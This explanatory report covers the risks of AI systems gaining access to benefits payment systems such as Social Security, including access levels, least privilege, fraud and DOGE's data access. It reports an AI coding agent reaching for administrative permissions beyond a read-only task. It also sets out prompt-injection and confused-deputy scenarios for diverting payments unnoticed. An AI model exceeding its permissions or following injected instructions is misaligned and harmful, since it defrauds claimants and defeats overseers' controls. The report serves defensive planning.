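# Risks from AI systems gaining access to critical government services such as social security payments

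## How benefits are paid and where AI is used

A benefits agency is a public body that decides who may receive social security or welfare, and how much. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) in these agencies to answer phone calls, sort medical files and look for fraud, and some want AI systems to carry out whole tasks. An AI system with access to a benefits service, or a person misusing such a system, could stop, corrupt or divert payments. Nobody has reported an AI system seizing a benefits service. Current knowledge of the risk comes from failures of older computer programs, tests of AI systems and hypothetical scenarios, which are not equally reliable.

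According to the US Social Security Administration's *A Historic Year* (2026), the agency (SSA) sends out about 75 million payments a month, totaling 1.6 trillion dollars a year, or roughly 1,800 dollars a payment. SSA has estimated that it accounts for about 23 percent of all federal spending, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### From claim to bank account

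The payment chain is the series of steps from a claim to money in a bank account: identity check, decision, record, payment file, release, and bank transfer. In the United States, the Social Security Administration (SSA) controls everything up to the payment file. The Treasury releases the money, and the banking system delivers it.

When a 67-year-old woman claims a retirement pension, SSA first verifies her identity by comparing details such as her name, Social Security number and date of birth with its own files. It then decides the claim, which for a pension is mostly arithmetic on her age and past earnings that a program can do. A disability claim takes far longer because staff at a state agency working for SSA have to read medical evidence and judge whether the claimant can work. SSA's commissioner reported an average of 184 days for initial disability claims in May 2026, with 862,000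 claims waiting (Bisignano, 2026, *Statement for the Record*).

Suppose the Social Security Administration (SSA) awards a claimant $1,500 a month. The agency records the amount, the start date and her bank account, then pays her from that record every month without deciding her case again each time. Payments can continue this way for decades with little further work, but any error in the record also recurs every month until somebody corrects it.

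People move, marry, die and change banks, so updating records is a large part of any benefits agency's work. SSA's processing centers, which correct payments, maintain records and handle complex new claims, had 4.8 million cases pending at the end of May 2026, according to Bisignano. Bank account details are especially sensitive. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article from AARP, the US organisation for older people, describes the case of Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in Alaska whose payments paused in 2025 after she closed her old account. She could not reach a person by telephone, was locked out of the website, and needed help from a senator's office to get her new account recorded.

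Before each payment date, computers at the Social Security Administration (SSA) use its records to produce a payment file, which lists names, amounts and account numbers. SSA sends the file to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of the Treasury that makes most federal payments. The bureau runs its own checks and releases the payments, the Federal Reserve passes the instructions to the recipients' banks, and the banks credit the accounts.

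Because the work is divided this way, SSA cannot move the money by itself, and the Treasury knows little about why anyone is on the list. If SSA has entered 1,700 dollars when she is legally entitled to 1,500, her line in the file looks like any other.

### Batches, old code and shared checks

SSA pays benefits in batches. Its computers process many records together at a set time instead of paying each person when something happens in their case. Most Social Security recipients are paid on one of three Wednesdays each month, depending on their birthday. Batching leaves time for someone to catch a mistake after the payment file is created and before the money arrives. If nobody catches it, the mistake may affect millions of payments.

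The file also becomes out of date during the interval. A Treasury official told Federal News Network in 2024 that shifting the date of SSA's file by one day produced "enormous savings", because so many people die each day.

Benefits agencies computerised early, and many still keep their core records on mainframes, with programs written in COBOL, a language that dates from 1959. This code has changed for decades along with the law. It pays people on time, but fewer and fewer programmers can read it, and changing one rule can alter amounts elsewhere. Agencies therefore tend to add new tools around the old core, and most uses of AI so far have followed that pattern.

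Shared data checks are a newer layer, and the best known in the US is Do Not Pay. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *About Do Not Pay*, federal agencies, and states that run federally funded programs, can use it to verify a recipient's identity, eligibility and bank account before paying. A 2019 act requires federal agencies to review payments through it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The aim is to move away from "pay-and-chase", in which an agency pays, learns later that the payment was wrong, and then tries to recover the money (Congressional Research Service, *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments*).

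Coverage grew very quickly in 2026. *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026), which restates the Treasury's October announcement, reports that 99 percent of federal programs had access by the end of the fiscal year, up from about 4 percent a year earlier. Miskell (2026), testifying for the Treasury, dated the 4 percent figure to fiscal 2024 and attributed it to legal and administrative barriers and a lack of engagement by agencies. A program with access is allowed to query the data, but the 99 percent figure doesn't measure how often programs do so or how well their staff handle the answers.

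The Treasury's screening is better evidence of use, because it happens when payments are released, regardless of what the agency has already done. During fiscal 2026 the Treasury screened more than 1.1 billion payments worth about 3.7 trillion dollars, and returned about 13,500, worth 175 million dollars, that would have gone to dead people. That is roughly one payment in 80,000. The returned payments averaged about 13,000 dollars, far above a normal monthly benefit, so some large payments must account for much of the total. According to an earlier Treasury release, *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals*, the Treasury sends a flagged payment back to the agency it came from for review before any money leaves. A check on who owns the receiving bank account also became fully operational on September 30, 2026, according to *Treasury Expands Do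 Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs*.

None of this requires AI. It is ordinary data matching, in which a program compares a name and number with a list. A death check doesn't catch a payment to a living person in the wrong amount, and it can delay money for a living person whom some file lists as dead. *Treasury Plugs SSA Data into Fraud-Busting Payment Shield* reports that the Treasury therefore requires agencies that use SSA's identity records through the system to verify each match independently before acting on it and, where the law requires it, to let the person contest an incorrect result first. GAO found that many of the underlying data sources were created to serve one program or legal requirement, not to support another agency's eligibility decisions. According to GAO, this also limits the use of AI for such decisions.

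### Rules, scores and agents

Three kinds of computer program matter here, though public debate often lumps together every program involved in benefits. One request shows how they differ. A recipient writes to say that she has moved to a new bank and that her husband died in March.

A fixed rule program follows instructions that a person wrote in advance. If the caller has passed the identity check and the new account number has the right format, the program replaces the old number with the new one. The same input gives the same result each time, and a programmer can point to the line of code responsible. Such a program can still be unsafe. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran on pre-coded rules, raised more than half a million inaccurate welfare debts.

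A statistical risk score comes from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. For a given request, the software might return 0.02 for a low probability of fraud, or 0.61 for a high one. The score has no effect until someone chooses the threshold above which a clerk reviews the case, and that choice determines how many honest people have to wait. Because the software finds the patterns itself rather than following written rules, a particular score can be hard to explain.

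An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks without approval of each step. It usually has a language model at its core, meaning a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce plausible continuations, and that further training has taught to follow instructions. The agent works in a loop:

1. The model receives a goal, the material so far (here the letter) and a list of tools it may use, such as "look up record" or "change bank account".
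2. It produces text, part of which names a tool and fills in the details.
3. Ordinary software around the model reads that text and runs the tool.
4. The result goes back to the model as new material, and the loop starts again until the model reports the task complete.

With the widow's letter, an agent might open her record, ask her for proof of identity, change the account, find that her husband's death could entitle her to a survivor's benefit, and start that claim. The agent can combine these steps without a rule written for the combination, which is much of its appeal to an agency with millions of pending cases. It also means that nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do with the next letter.

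The model only produces text. The effects of that text depend on the software around the model and on the permissions (authorisations to perform particular actions) that the agency has given that software. The same model could draft a reply in one office and alter bank accounts in another. A telephone bot that can only answer questions is therefore AI but hardly counts as an agent in this sense.

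### What AI does in benefits agencies in late 2026

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has used AI for more than 20 years, according to its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*, which uses "super intelligence" for what its linked documents still call artificial intelligence. Much of that use was for simple clerical tasks. An inventory from the Social Security Administration (2024) lists image recognition that finds duplicate documents in a case file and software that reads handwriting on standard forms.

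The most visible system in use is the telephone bot, which SSA introduced on its national helpline in April 2025. Callers now reach it before they reach a person. In September 2025, automated self-service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls, or 31 percent, according to agency figures that AARP reports. Bisignano's figure for 2026 is much higher, at nearly 74 percent, but it doesn't measure how many calls AI handles because it also includes callbacks, in which staff ring the person back.

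A call that the bot handles may still leave the caller's problem unsolved. AARP called the helpline about 25 times, in a test it describes as unscientific, and found that the bot sometimes failed on basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits, or confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate payment for people with little money. A client of a Philadelphia legal aid office asked about a disability overpayment and was told about railroad pensions. Kristen Dama, the office's managing attorney, also said that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch. Wrong answers like these do not change a caller's record, but a caller who gives up because of them can lose a benefit.

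Claims work affects payments more directly. SSA has been testing and using an AI tool that organises medical records, which can run to a thousand pages or more for one applicant. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal source of money for new technology, is supporting further work, described in its *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. SSA intends to enhance its case processing system and a tool that analyses medical language. The person who decides the claim may then read what the software presents, so the software can influence the decision without making it. Dama would accept AI that approves people who plainly meet the disability standard, but she worries about an algorithm finding someone not disabled with no human involved.

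Other improvements in the same area owe little to AI. Robles (2026), in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, reports that SSA can now obtain structured medical records within seconds or minutes. This speed comes from a faster connection between databases. Bisignano expects "process improvements and improved automation" to cut the processing centers' backlog by about a million actions in fiscal 2027, but it is unclear whether that automation involves AI.

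SSA has withdrawn at least one system, an anti-fraud algorithm for benefit claims made by telephone. It announced the algorithm in April 2025 and scrapped it shortly after it began. SSA held each claim for three days while the program checked the caller. According to a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, the system flagged two claims out of more than 110,000 as potentially fraudulent and slowed claim processing by 25 percent. The program may have missed some fraud, so the two flagged claims don't show how much there was, but they were a poor reason to delay everyone else's claims.

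AI agents at the Social Security Administration (SSA) are mostly still plans. The agency's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), dated August 14, invited outside ideas on using "AI and agentic AI capabilities across its programs, workforce, and infrastructure". The topics included basic technical architecture, staff training and governance. The notice was for planning only and did not commit SSA to buying anything. Bennett (2026) reports in *Social Security chief identifies 'first solution' as program faces funding concerns* that the commissioner again outlined plans in October to improve service with AI. Since SSA was still asking for ideas about architecture in August, it is unlikely to have had agents changing benefit records on a large scale by December, though a small internal trial could easily escape notice.

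Australia distinguishes automation from AI more explicitly. Services Australia, the agency that pays most of the country's welfare benefits, says in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, "We do not use AI to process claims." It does use automation for payments. It also uses AI in compliance, auditing and decision-making processes, where it promises that a human takes the final decision or action. The public can also talk to its digital assistants. The statement is dated October 10, 2025, so these practices may have changed by the end of 2026.

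The agency had by then tried machine learning in peripheral parts of its claims work. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in 2025 on two models. One ranked potential debts so that staff could first review those where they were likely to find that nothing was owed. The other flagged claims at high risk of fraud for a trained analyst to review, while unflagged claims went ahead as usual. Services Australia described both models as "non-decision making". The digital rights advocate Asher Wolf called that a contradiction in terms, because a prediction determines whom the agency investigates. Both have a point, since the analyst decides whether there was fraud, but a flagged claimant faces scrutiny, and probably a delay, that other claimants avoid.

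American states run many benefits themselves, including unemployment insurance and food assistance. PYMNTS's *Urban Institute Urges Guardrails as Governments Experiment With Agentic AI* (2026), a September article on new guidance from a Washington research institute, reports that state and local governments are beginning to experiment with AI systems that can take actions by themselves. This is weak evidence about benefits, because an agent in such an experiment might just schedule appointments or assemble documents. It does not establish that any state lets an agent approve a claim or redirect a payment.

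### An invented agency

Real agencies publish only some of their figures, which makes it hard to work out how far a given failure would spread. An invented agency avoids this problem, and its figures are round so that readers can check the sums.

| Feature of the invented agency | Fixed number | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10 million | |
| Benefit | 1,500 dollars a month each | 15 billion dollars a month |
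| Payment batches | 4 a month, one a week | 2.5 million payments and 3.75 billion dollars in each |
| Record changes | 20,000 a day on 22 working days a month | 440,000 a month |
| Changes of bank account, included in the record changes | 2,000 a day | 44,000 a month |

Each recipient belongs to one batch and receives one payment a month. The agency makes between a seventh and an eighth as many payments as SSA.

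Bank account changes affect fewer than one recipient in 200 in any month, assuming nobody changes twice. A single day's changes redirect 3 million dollars a month in payments, and a month's changes redirect 66 million. If the changes fall evenly across the four groups, each weekly batch includes about 11,000 payments, worth 16.5 million dollars, to accounts that have changed since the recipient's last payment. The other roughly 2,489,000 payments go to the same accounts as the month before.

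## What counts as access to a payment system

An AI system has access to a payment system if it can in any way read, change or influence what happens in the payment chain. At the invented agency, a tool that looks up records has access and could expose people's bank details. The program that sends out the weekly batch also has access, and it handles 3.75 billion dollars at a time. To judge how much harm an AI system could do, an agency needs to know which actions the system can take, and whether it takes them directly or through someone else.

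### A scale of access

Security staff usually start by separating read access from write access. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), an audit of the systems that send out most US federal payments, defines read-only access as the ability to read saved data, and read and write access as the ability to also change, delete or add data. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a set of permissions for AI agents in companies, separates the two because reading mainly creates a risk of leaks, while writing can make lasting changes and let an agent impersonate someone else. The fictional company in the paper's dataset never lets agents write to databases.

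Benefits work needs finer divisions, because some kinds of writing reach one person and others reach everyone.

| Kind of access | What an AI system could do at the invented agency | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records | See names, amounts and account numbers, and pass them on | Details of up to 10 million people, but no payment changes |
| Recommending decisions | Advise a clerk to approve, refuse or change something | Up to 20,000 record changes a day, if clerks follow the advice |
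| Changing a record | Enter a new amount, status or bank account | One person and 1,500 dollars a month for each change |
| Changing rules or code | Alter who qualifies, or how the program works out amounts | 2.5 million people in the next batch, 10 million within a month |
| Managing permissions | Give any user, including itself, any other kind of access | No payment directly, but every limit on the other kinds |
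| Releasing money | Send a batch or hold it back | 2.5 million payments at once |

If a faulty code change cut every benefit by 1 percent, or 15 dollars, the next batch would fall short by 37.5 million dollars and a month's payments by 150 million. To do the same damage one record at a time, a system would have to alter 10 million records, as many as the agency normally changes in 500 working days. Staff would probably notice such a surge, whereas the code change might appear as a single line in a log.

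The ability to release money, listed last in the table, isn't always the most dangerous kind of access. A system that can only release files prepared by others can delay or stop payments but can't choose who receives them. In the United States, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General, one official creates a payment schedule and another examines and certifies it before the Treasury pays. A system would need both roles to invent a payee and send the money. Permission management is dangerous because it lets a system acquire roles that the agency meant to keep separate.

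The scale also leaves out how independently a system acts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) grades independence separately from permission, with five levels: observing, proposing, acting after human approval, acting alone within limits, and delegating to other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from an agent's capability. A useful description of an agent therefore includes both what it can do and how independently it can do it, such as "can change bank accounts after a clerk approves each change". The approval matters because an agent that carries out actions fails by doing something unwanted, rather than by giving bad advice as an adviser does (*Separating Capability from Permission*, 2026).

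*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) objects to giving an agent a single grade, because the same agent may do both trivial and consequential things. An agent at the invented agency, for example, might both book appointments and change a bank account. The objection is sound, so each action should be graded separately. The paper suggests recording the required permission, warning signs, checkpoint and means of recovery for each class of action.

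### Access nobody approved, and access through others

Officials grant access when they approve an account, a role or a connection between systems. An AI system, or a person using one, gains unauthorised access by going beyond what officials approved, for instance with a stolen password or through a software flaw. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, makes a similar distinction about future systems. People may deliberately give these systems broad access, or the systems may exploit vulnerabilities to expand their access. Apollo expects that both could happen together.

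A case at the Treasury fits neither description neatly. In early 2025 the Bureau of the Fiscal Service gave an employee from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration drive to modernise federal technology, access to several payment systems. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reports that the employee should have had read-only access to the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to create and certify payment files. The access request had changed several times, and its last entry was "read/write". An administrator misread what officials had approved and granted write access, which the bureau withdrew within a day. GAO found that the employee changed no data, and bureau officials did not believe the employee knew about the extra access.

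This involved a person, not an AI, but an administrator could make the same mistake with an agent's account. A person may never discover an extra permission, but it could appear in the list of tools given to an agent's model. The permissions an account actually has matter more than those listed on its approval form.

An AI system can also try to use more access than its task requires. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes one such incident. A staff member asked the company's model, Claude, to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it. Claude may have chosen the broad role only because it was the easiest way to complete the task, so the incident doesn't show that it wanted control.

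Indirect access does not require an account. A second DOGE employee had what the bureau called "over the shoulder" access, which let the employee ask staff to open any payment system and show particular data. The bureau could not give GAO a full list of the systems involved because this kind of access left no logs linked directly to the employee.

An AI system can also act through others' access. It can advise a clerk who then makes a change, write code that a programmer installs, or message another agent that has the necessary permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose outputs other agents trust without checking. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists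 call the agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted system tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The scenario shows why a list of each system's permissions can badly understate the effects that system can have.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, suggest working through these questions before an AI system goes into use by examining three things outside the model. The deployment context is the task and the place where the system does it. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let the system affect the world, such as an internet connection or a link to a database. Permissions authorise the system to use its abilities through those affordances.

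Affordances and permissions are easy to confuse. For example, a system connected to a social media site may be able to read posts but lack permission to publish them. Permission to publish is also useless to a system until somebody connects it to the site.

Suppose the hypothetical agency wants an AI agent to answer phone calls and update bank details. The agent would handle half of the 2,000 daily changes of account.

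The review starts with the deployment context, which Stix and colleagues call high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and would be likely to spread because of features such as complexity or lack of time. Their main examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. These do not include benefits payments, but Stix and colleagues note that a European cybersecurity directive counts public administration as a highly critical sector. A bot that only answers general questions would probably not make the context high-stakes. Their checklist also covers whether a particular permission would do so, and the power to redirect someone's income plausibly would. The agency has some time to catch a mistake before the next payment, but a faulty AI agent could repeat the same mistake with a thousand callers a day.

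Fraud carried out through human call handlers is a reason for caution. According to the Social Security Administration's *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025), about 40 percent of Social Security direct deposit fraud involved someone calling to change bank details. The agency concluded that asking identifying questions was no longer enough. Under a March 2026 notice summarised in PolicyRisk's *SSA Bans Phone Changes for Secure Benefit Updates* (2026), callers must first generate an eight-digit PIN through an online account or prove their identity in another way.

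The agency then asks whether the task requires each affordance and permission in the proposal, and what harm each would allow. Stix and colleagues recommend least privilege, the rule that each person or system gets only the permissions its task requires.

| Proposed for the call agent | Does the task require it? | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | No | Remove it and supply the agency's own guidance |
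| Search of all 10 million records | No | Open only the record of the caller who has passed the identity check |
| Change of bank account | Yes | Allow one change per call, after separate software has checked the PIN |
| Deletion of the old account number | No | Mark it as closed and keep it, so that staff can restore it |
| Change of address and telephone number | No | Pass the request to a clerk, so that the agent cannot also redirect a warning letter |

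If every change on a given day went wrong, an agent with the narrower access would misdirect $1.5 million a month until somebody corrected the records. An agent free to edit any record could in principle redirect the whole $15 billion.

Stix and colleagues also ask whether an AI system could persuade people to give it more access. This raises the question of whether the call agent should be allowed to ask a clerk to open a second record when a caller mentions her husband. Such requests would make the agent more helpful, but a busy clerk might grant them without thinking.

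Even the narrow version goes beyond the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, which limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Directorate also advises organisations to consider simpler solutions. A fixed form is enough to change a bank account. If the agent explained the form and the caller entered the account number, the agency would have little reason to give the agent write access.

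An agency has to copy the right rules into the software. Government Executive's *SSA said it removed strict ID requirements on its phone line* (2025) reports that SSA's staff instructions still required a PIN after the agency had called the PIN optional in a regulatory filing. A designer who relied on the filing would have given an AI agent looser permissions than the human staff had.

### Four hard cases

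Suppose an AI adviser cannot change records itself but makes recommendations on all 20,000 daily record changes, and clerks accept 98 percent of them. If the 400 recommendations they reject are exactly the wrong ones, the clerks are making the decisions. But the acceptance rate would be the same if they rejected 400 good recommendations and accepted every bad one, and then the adviser would effectively have write access. The agency could tell the difference by planting known errors and counting how many the clerks catch. Until it has done so, it should treat the adviser as able to change records, since clerks short of time may accept whatever they see.

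A coding agent that maintains the payment program may never open a claimant's record, yet its work can affect all 10 million people. How much access it has depends on who installs the code. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that access to a code repository does not imply authority to put the code into use. An agent with both can change the payment rules directly. If a programmer installs the agent's work, its access is indirect, and how limited that access is depends on how thoroughly the programmer reviews the code.

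Organisations differ widely in how much software work they give to AI. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes several that build safety-critical systems and let AI complete only small pieces of code inside components that people have designed. Another lets agents help write requirements, code and tests, while people mostly oversee the work. Yet another uses autonomous agents to analyse and modernise old systems, which agencies with COBOL programs might also want to do. When the same agent writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misreading of the law into both, and the program will then pass its tests despite the error.

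A model that only produces fraud scores needs no account on the payment system, but together with a program that suspends payment whenever a score passes a threshold, it can change a record. Suppose the two check the invented agency's 44,000 monthly changes of bank account and suspend payment for 1 percent. Then 440 people go without 1,500 dollars each before any clerk has looked at their cases. Lowering the threshold to catch 5 percent would raise the number to 2,200. Setting the threshold should therefore be classed with changing the rules, and so should replacing the model, because a new model can score the same people differently. The surrounding procedure matters too, since SSA's abandoned check on telephone claims delayed everyone, including people it did not flag.

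The last case is a claimant's own AI agent, which fills in forms from outside. The agency has given it no permissions and may not know it exists. It uses the claimant's login and can do whatever she can, so it can normally reach only her record, but a badly built website may let it affect other people's. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user. Outside agents could also cause trouble if many of them made the same mistake. If 1 percent of the agency's recipients used the same assistant and it misread the same question, the agency would receive 100,000 wrong forms, equal to five days of normal record changes. The agency can't restrict the assistant itself, but it can restrict what its website accepts.

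### Limiting access to a model nobody fully understands

Stix and colleagues are concerned with disasters in which an AI system causes harm on a national scale or worse and people struggle to contain it, which is far more serious than a misdirected pension. Researchers disagree about which abilities would make such a disaster possible, how those abilities combine and at what level they become dangerous. Stix and colleagues concentrate on access because an organisation can decide what to connect a model to despite this uncertainty.

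The argument also applies well to ordinary failures at a benefits agency. If separate software rejects every change except one to the caller's own record, the same limit applies whether the model is confused, brilliant or pursuing some goal of its own. Officials can work out the largest loss without knowing which kind they have bought. But they need to enforce the limit outside the model, because the model might not follow an instruction in its own text.

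An agent restricted to changing one account can still enter the wrong number there. A more capable model is also more likely to find a flaw in the surrounding software or persuade a clerk to act for it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that future systems might get around such restrictions through persuasion or in ways nobody can yet foresee. An agency can therefore limit the damage from routine errors while knowing little about the model, but it still has to take the model's abilities into account.

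There is also the practical objection that useful work often requires broad access. The widow with the new bank account also needed to claim survivor's benefit, and the call agent described above could not have started that claim. Stix and colleagues accept that their restrictions make AI systems less useful, and they expect economic pressure to loosen those restrictions.

The agency can resolve part of the conflict by setting separate limits on which actions an agent can take and how many people they can affect. An agent could be allowed to take five different actions on the widow's record and none on anyone else's. It could then finish her case, and a mistake would affect only one household. This works much less well for a coding agent, whose changes are useful because they apply to everybody.

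Permissions also tend to grow after a system goes into use. The best figures come from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking, and that this share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let it run almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from an Anthropic study, that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that people grant it more freedom as they gain experience.

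Programmers can loosen these settings for themselves, but a clerk at a benefits agency normally can't, so the figures are a poor guide to how fast access would grow there. The temptation to loosen them is the same, though, because each approval request takes time and most turn out to be harmless. In the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing scenario, the organisation grants broad access to reduce friction and examines permissions only when it first installs the agent. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the whole review at fixed intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one under the same permissions.

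## Attackers, insiders and tampered models

The permissions that let an agency run its service can also help people who want to steal from the service or turn it against its claimants. They might be strangers on the telephone, officials with legitimate accounts, or people who tampered with an AI model before the agency bought it. Evidence about strangers and officials comes largely from real events, while evidence about tampered models comes mostly from experiments.

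### Chatbots posing as beneficiaries

In the clearest known case of criminals using AI to divert benefits, they used an AI-powered chatbot to impersonate beneficiaries, contact customer service staff and redirect monthly payments to other accounts. SSA OIG (2023), the inspector general's office that investigates fraud against SSA, described the recent investigation to a House subcommittee in July 2023. The chatbot's numbers came from overseas. Rings of "money mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on, collected the proceeds inside the United States.

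The chatbot deceived SSA employees who had access to records it couldn't reach directly. The criminals presumably still needed their victims' personal details, accounts to receive the money and people to empty those accounts. AI did the work of talking to staff, and unlike a person, it can hold many conversations at once. Human callers were already committing this kind of fraud, so AI probably reduced the labour it required. The inspector general's statement doesn't specify the number of victims, the amount stolen or how much the chatbot did without human help.

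Suppose criminals make 20 of the invented agency's 2,000 daily bank account changes. Over a month of 22 working days, they redirect the payments of 440 people. If each victim loses one payment before complaining, the criminals collect $660,000. The agency's total spending would look normal at first, because it would still send the right amounts on the right days. The first sign of trouble would probably be calls from people whose money had not arrived.

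SSA's efforts to stop telephone fraud also affected honest people. In March 2025 the agency announced that beneficiaries could no longer change their bank details by phone, and then that it would stop verifying identity by phone for other services. *Trump Administration, DOGE Activities Risk SSA Operations and Security of Personal Data*, a paper from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute that opposed the changes, cites an internal SSA estimate of more than 4 million additional office visits a year. The institute expected the changes to reduce fraud only marginally.

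By 2026 the inspector general's office had a longer list of concerns. Anderson (2026) told Congress in June, in *Written Testimony*, that criminals can use AI to run imposter scams, forge identity documents, fake audio or video, and divert direct deposits through chatbots. They can also invent people with plausible personal details, known as synthetic identities, and claim benefits in their names. Anderson gave these as examples of what AI makes possible and did not say how many cases of each the office had found.

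Nobody has published a reliable figure for AI-assisted benefit theft. SSA estimated 11.3 billion dollars in improper payments for fiscal 2025, a figure Anderson also cites, but that total includes honest mistakes and 2 billion dollars of underpayments. *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026) reports that the FBI put Americans' losses from AI-related crime in 2025 at more than 893 million dollars, but that figure covers all victims, not just benefits agencies and their claimants, and excludes unreported crimes.

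Officials largely agree on the direction of change. *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts* (Graham, 2026) quotes Chad Bungard, the chief strategy officer of SSA's inspector general's office, on how criminals and the government are both turning to AI. *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is ‘all about prevention’ and collaboration* (Bracken, 2026) reports that technology officials from the Treasury and two other financial bodies said in October that collaboration had helped agencies stay ahead of fraudsters. The officials may be right, but they were judging their own work and could not account for fraud that nobody had noticed.

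### Instructions hidden in a letter

When an AI agent takes over a clerk's work, a criminal can try to deceive the agent instead. One method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads so that it follows them. A language model receives both the agency's instructions and the claimant's letter as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell commands from content. In May 2026 guidance written with five other cyber agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a malicious email that causes an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware.

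At the invented agency, a letter about a new bank account might include a line asking the AI agent to update several other people's accounts too. The sender would not need a password or an accomplice in the office. If the agent could edit any record, it would become a confused deputy, a program that uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The trick would achieve very little if the agent could open only the sender's own record.

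In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, described earlier, the attacker never has to defeat the controls on the organisation's financial systems, only those on a minor tool. The same steps could occur with bank account changes:

1. The invented agency lets an agent handle all 2,000 daily changes and, to avoid delays, gives it write access to every record.
2. The program that prepares the weekly payment file comes to accept whatever the agent enters.
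3. A criminal takes over a small outside tool that the agent uses, such as one that looks up a bank's name from its code.
4. The tool starts returning instructions along with the bank names. The agent follows them and enters new account numbers for people who never asked for a change.
5. The log lists every change under the agent's own authorised account.

The last step makes the theft harder to detect. In the procurement scenario, the fraudulent actions trigger no alerts, and they look legitimate in the audit logs because a trusted agent carried them out. An auditor at the benefits agency could confirm that the agent changed an account, but would need the original request to learn whether the recipient had asked for the change. Working slowly would also help the criminal avoid detection. Twenty extra changes would not stand out on an ordinary day, but redirecting a whole batch would take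 2.5 million changes, which even a simple daily count would reveal.

In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer support agent uses an outside scheduling component and relies on authorisation decisions it stored earlier. An attacker who takes over the component can use sensitive account functions that should require a new check for each request, and can then reach agents that handle billing and refunds. In benefits work, an agent might verify a caller's identity once and still treat the call as verified when it opens somebody else's record.

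Both scenarios are hypothetical, but the underlying weakness is real. The six agencies treat prompt injection as a vulnerability that agents inherit from their language models. Whether an attack on a payment succeeds also depends on how the paying agency has connected the agent to its systems.

### Breaking into old systems

An intruder could also attack the older computers underneath. The intruder would have to find a way in, understand the payment program and change it without causing an obvious breakdown. AI can help with each step by searching for flaws, explaining unfamiliar code and suggesting changes. Some agencies' COBOL programs may have been slightly protected, by accident, because few people can still read them, but a model that helps an agency understand its old code could also help an intruder.

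The public evidence from 2026 is more about opportunities for attack than actual damage to benefits. Anderson's examples of AI-enabled crime involve impersonation and forgery, and none includes a break-in that altered SSA's payment program. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that every tool, data source and memory store connected to an agent gives attackers another possible way in. New AI tools can therefore make an old system easier for attackers to reach, even if nobody changes its code.

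Staffing also affects the risk. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reported in 2025 that SSA planned to cut 7,000 jobs and had offered departure payments to cybersecurity experts and system architects, among others. The center was worried about outages, but losing people who understand the agency's systems would also make it harder to recognise an unauthorised change or repair the damage.

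### DOGE's access and the courts

Insiders already have much of what an outsider must steal, including accounts, knowledge of the records and sometimes authority over other staff. The most important recent example is the access that DOGE, the Trump administration's modernisation drive, began obtaining in early 2025. This access was mainly by people rather than AI systems, and it involved both lawful and disputed orders rather than hacking.

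The Treasury's mistaken grant of write access, described earlier, lasted less than a day. Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025 at least seven DOGE staff at SSA had read-only access to Numident, the master file of people who hold or have applied for Social Security numbers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025), a federal appeals judge wrote that DOGE's unrestricted access to SSA data had exceeded that of all but a few of the agency's most trusted employees.

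*The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) found that key DOGE members had taken permanent jobs at SSA, including as its top technology officials. In a 2026 court filing, the government said it had removed DOGE members' data access as of the beginning of the year and that SSA had no plans to bring DOGE back, according to The Washington Post's *Trump officials planned to mark 2.7 million living people as dead*. Removing the team's access does not by itself determine what data former members can reach as regular employees.

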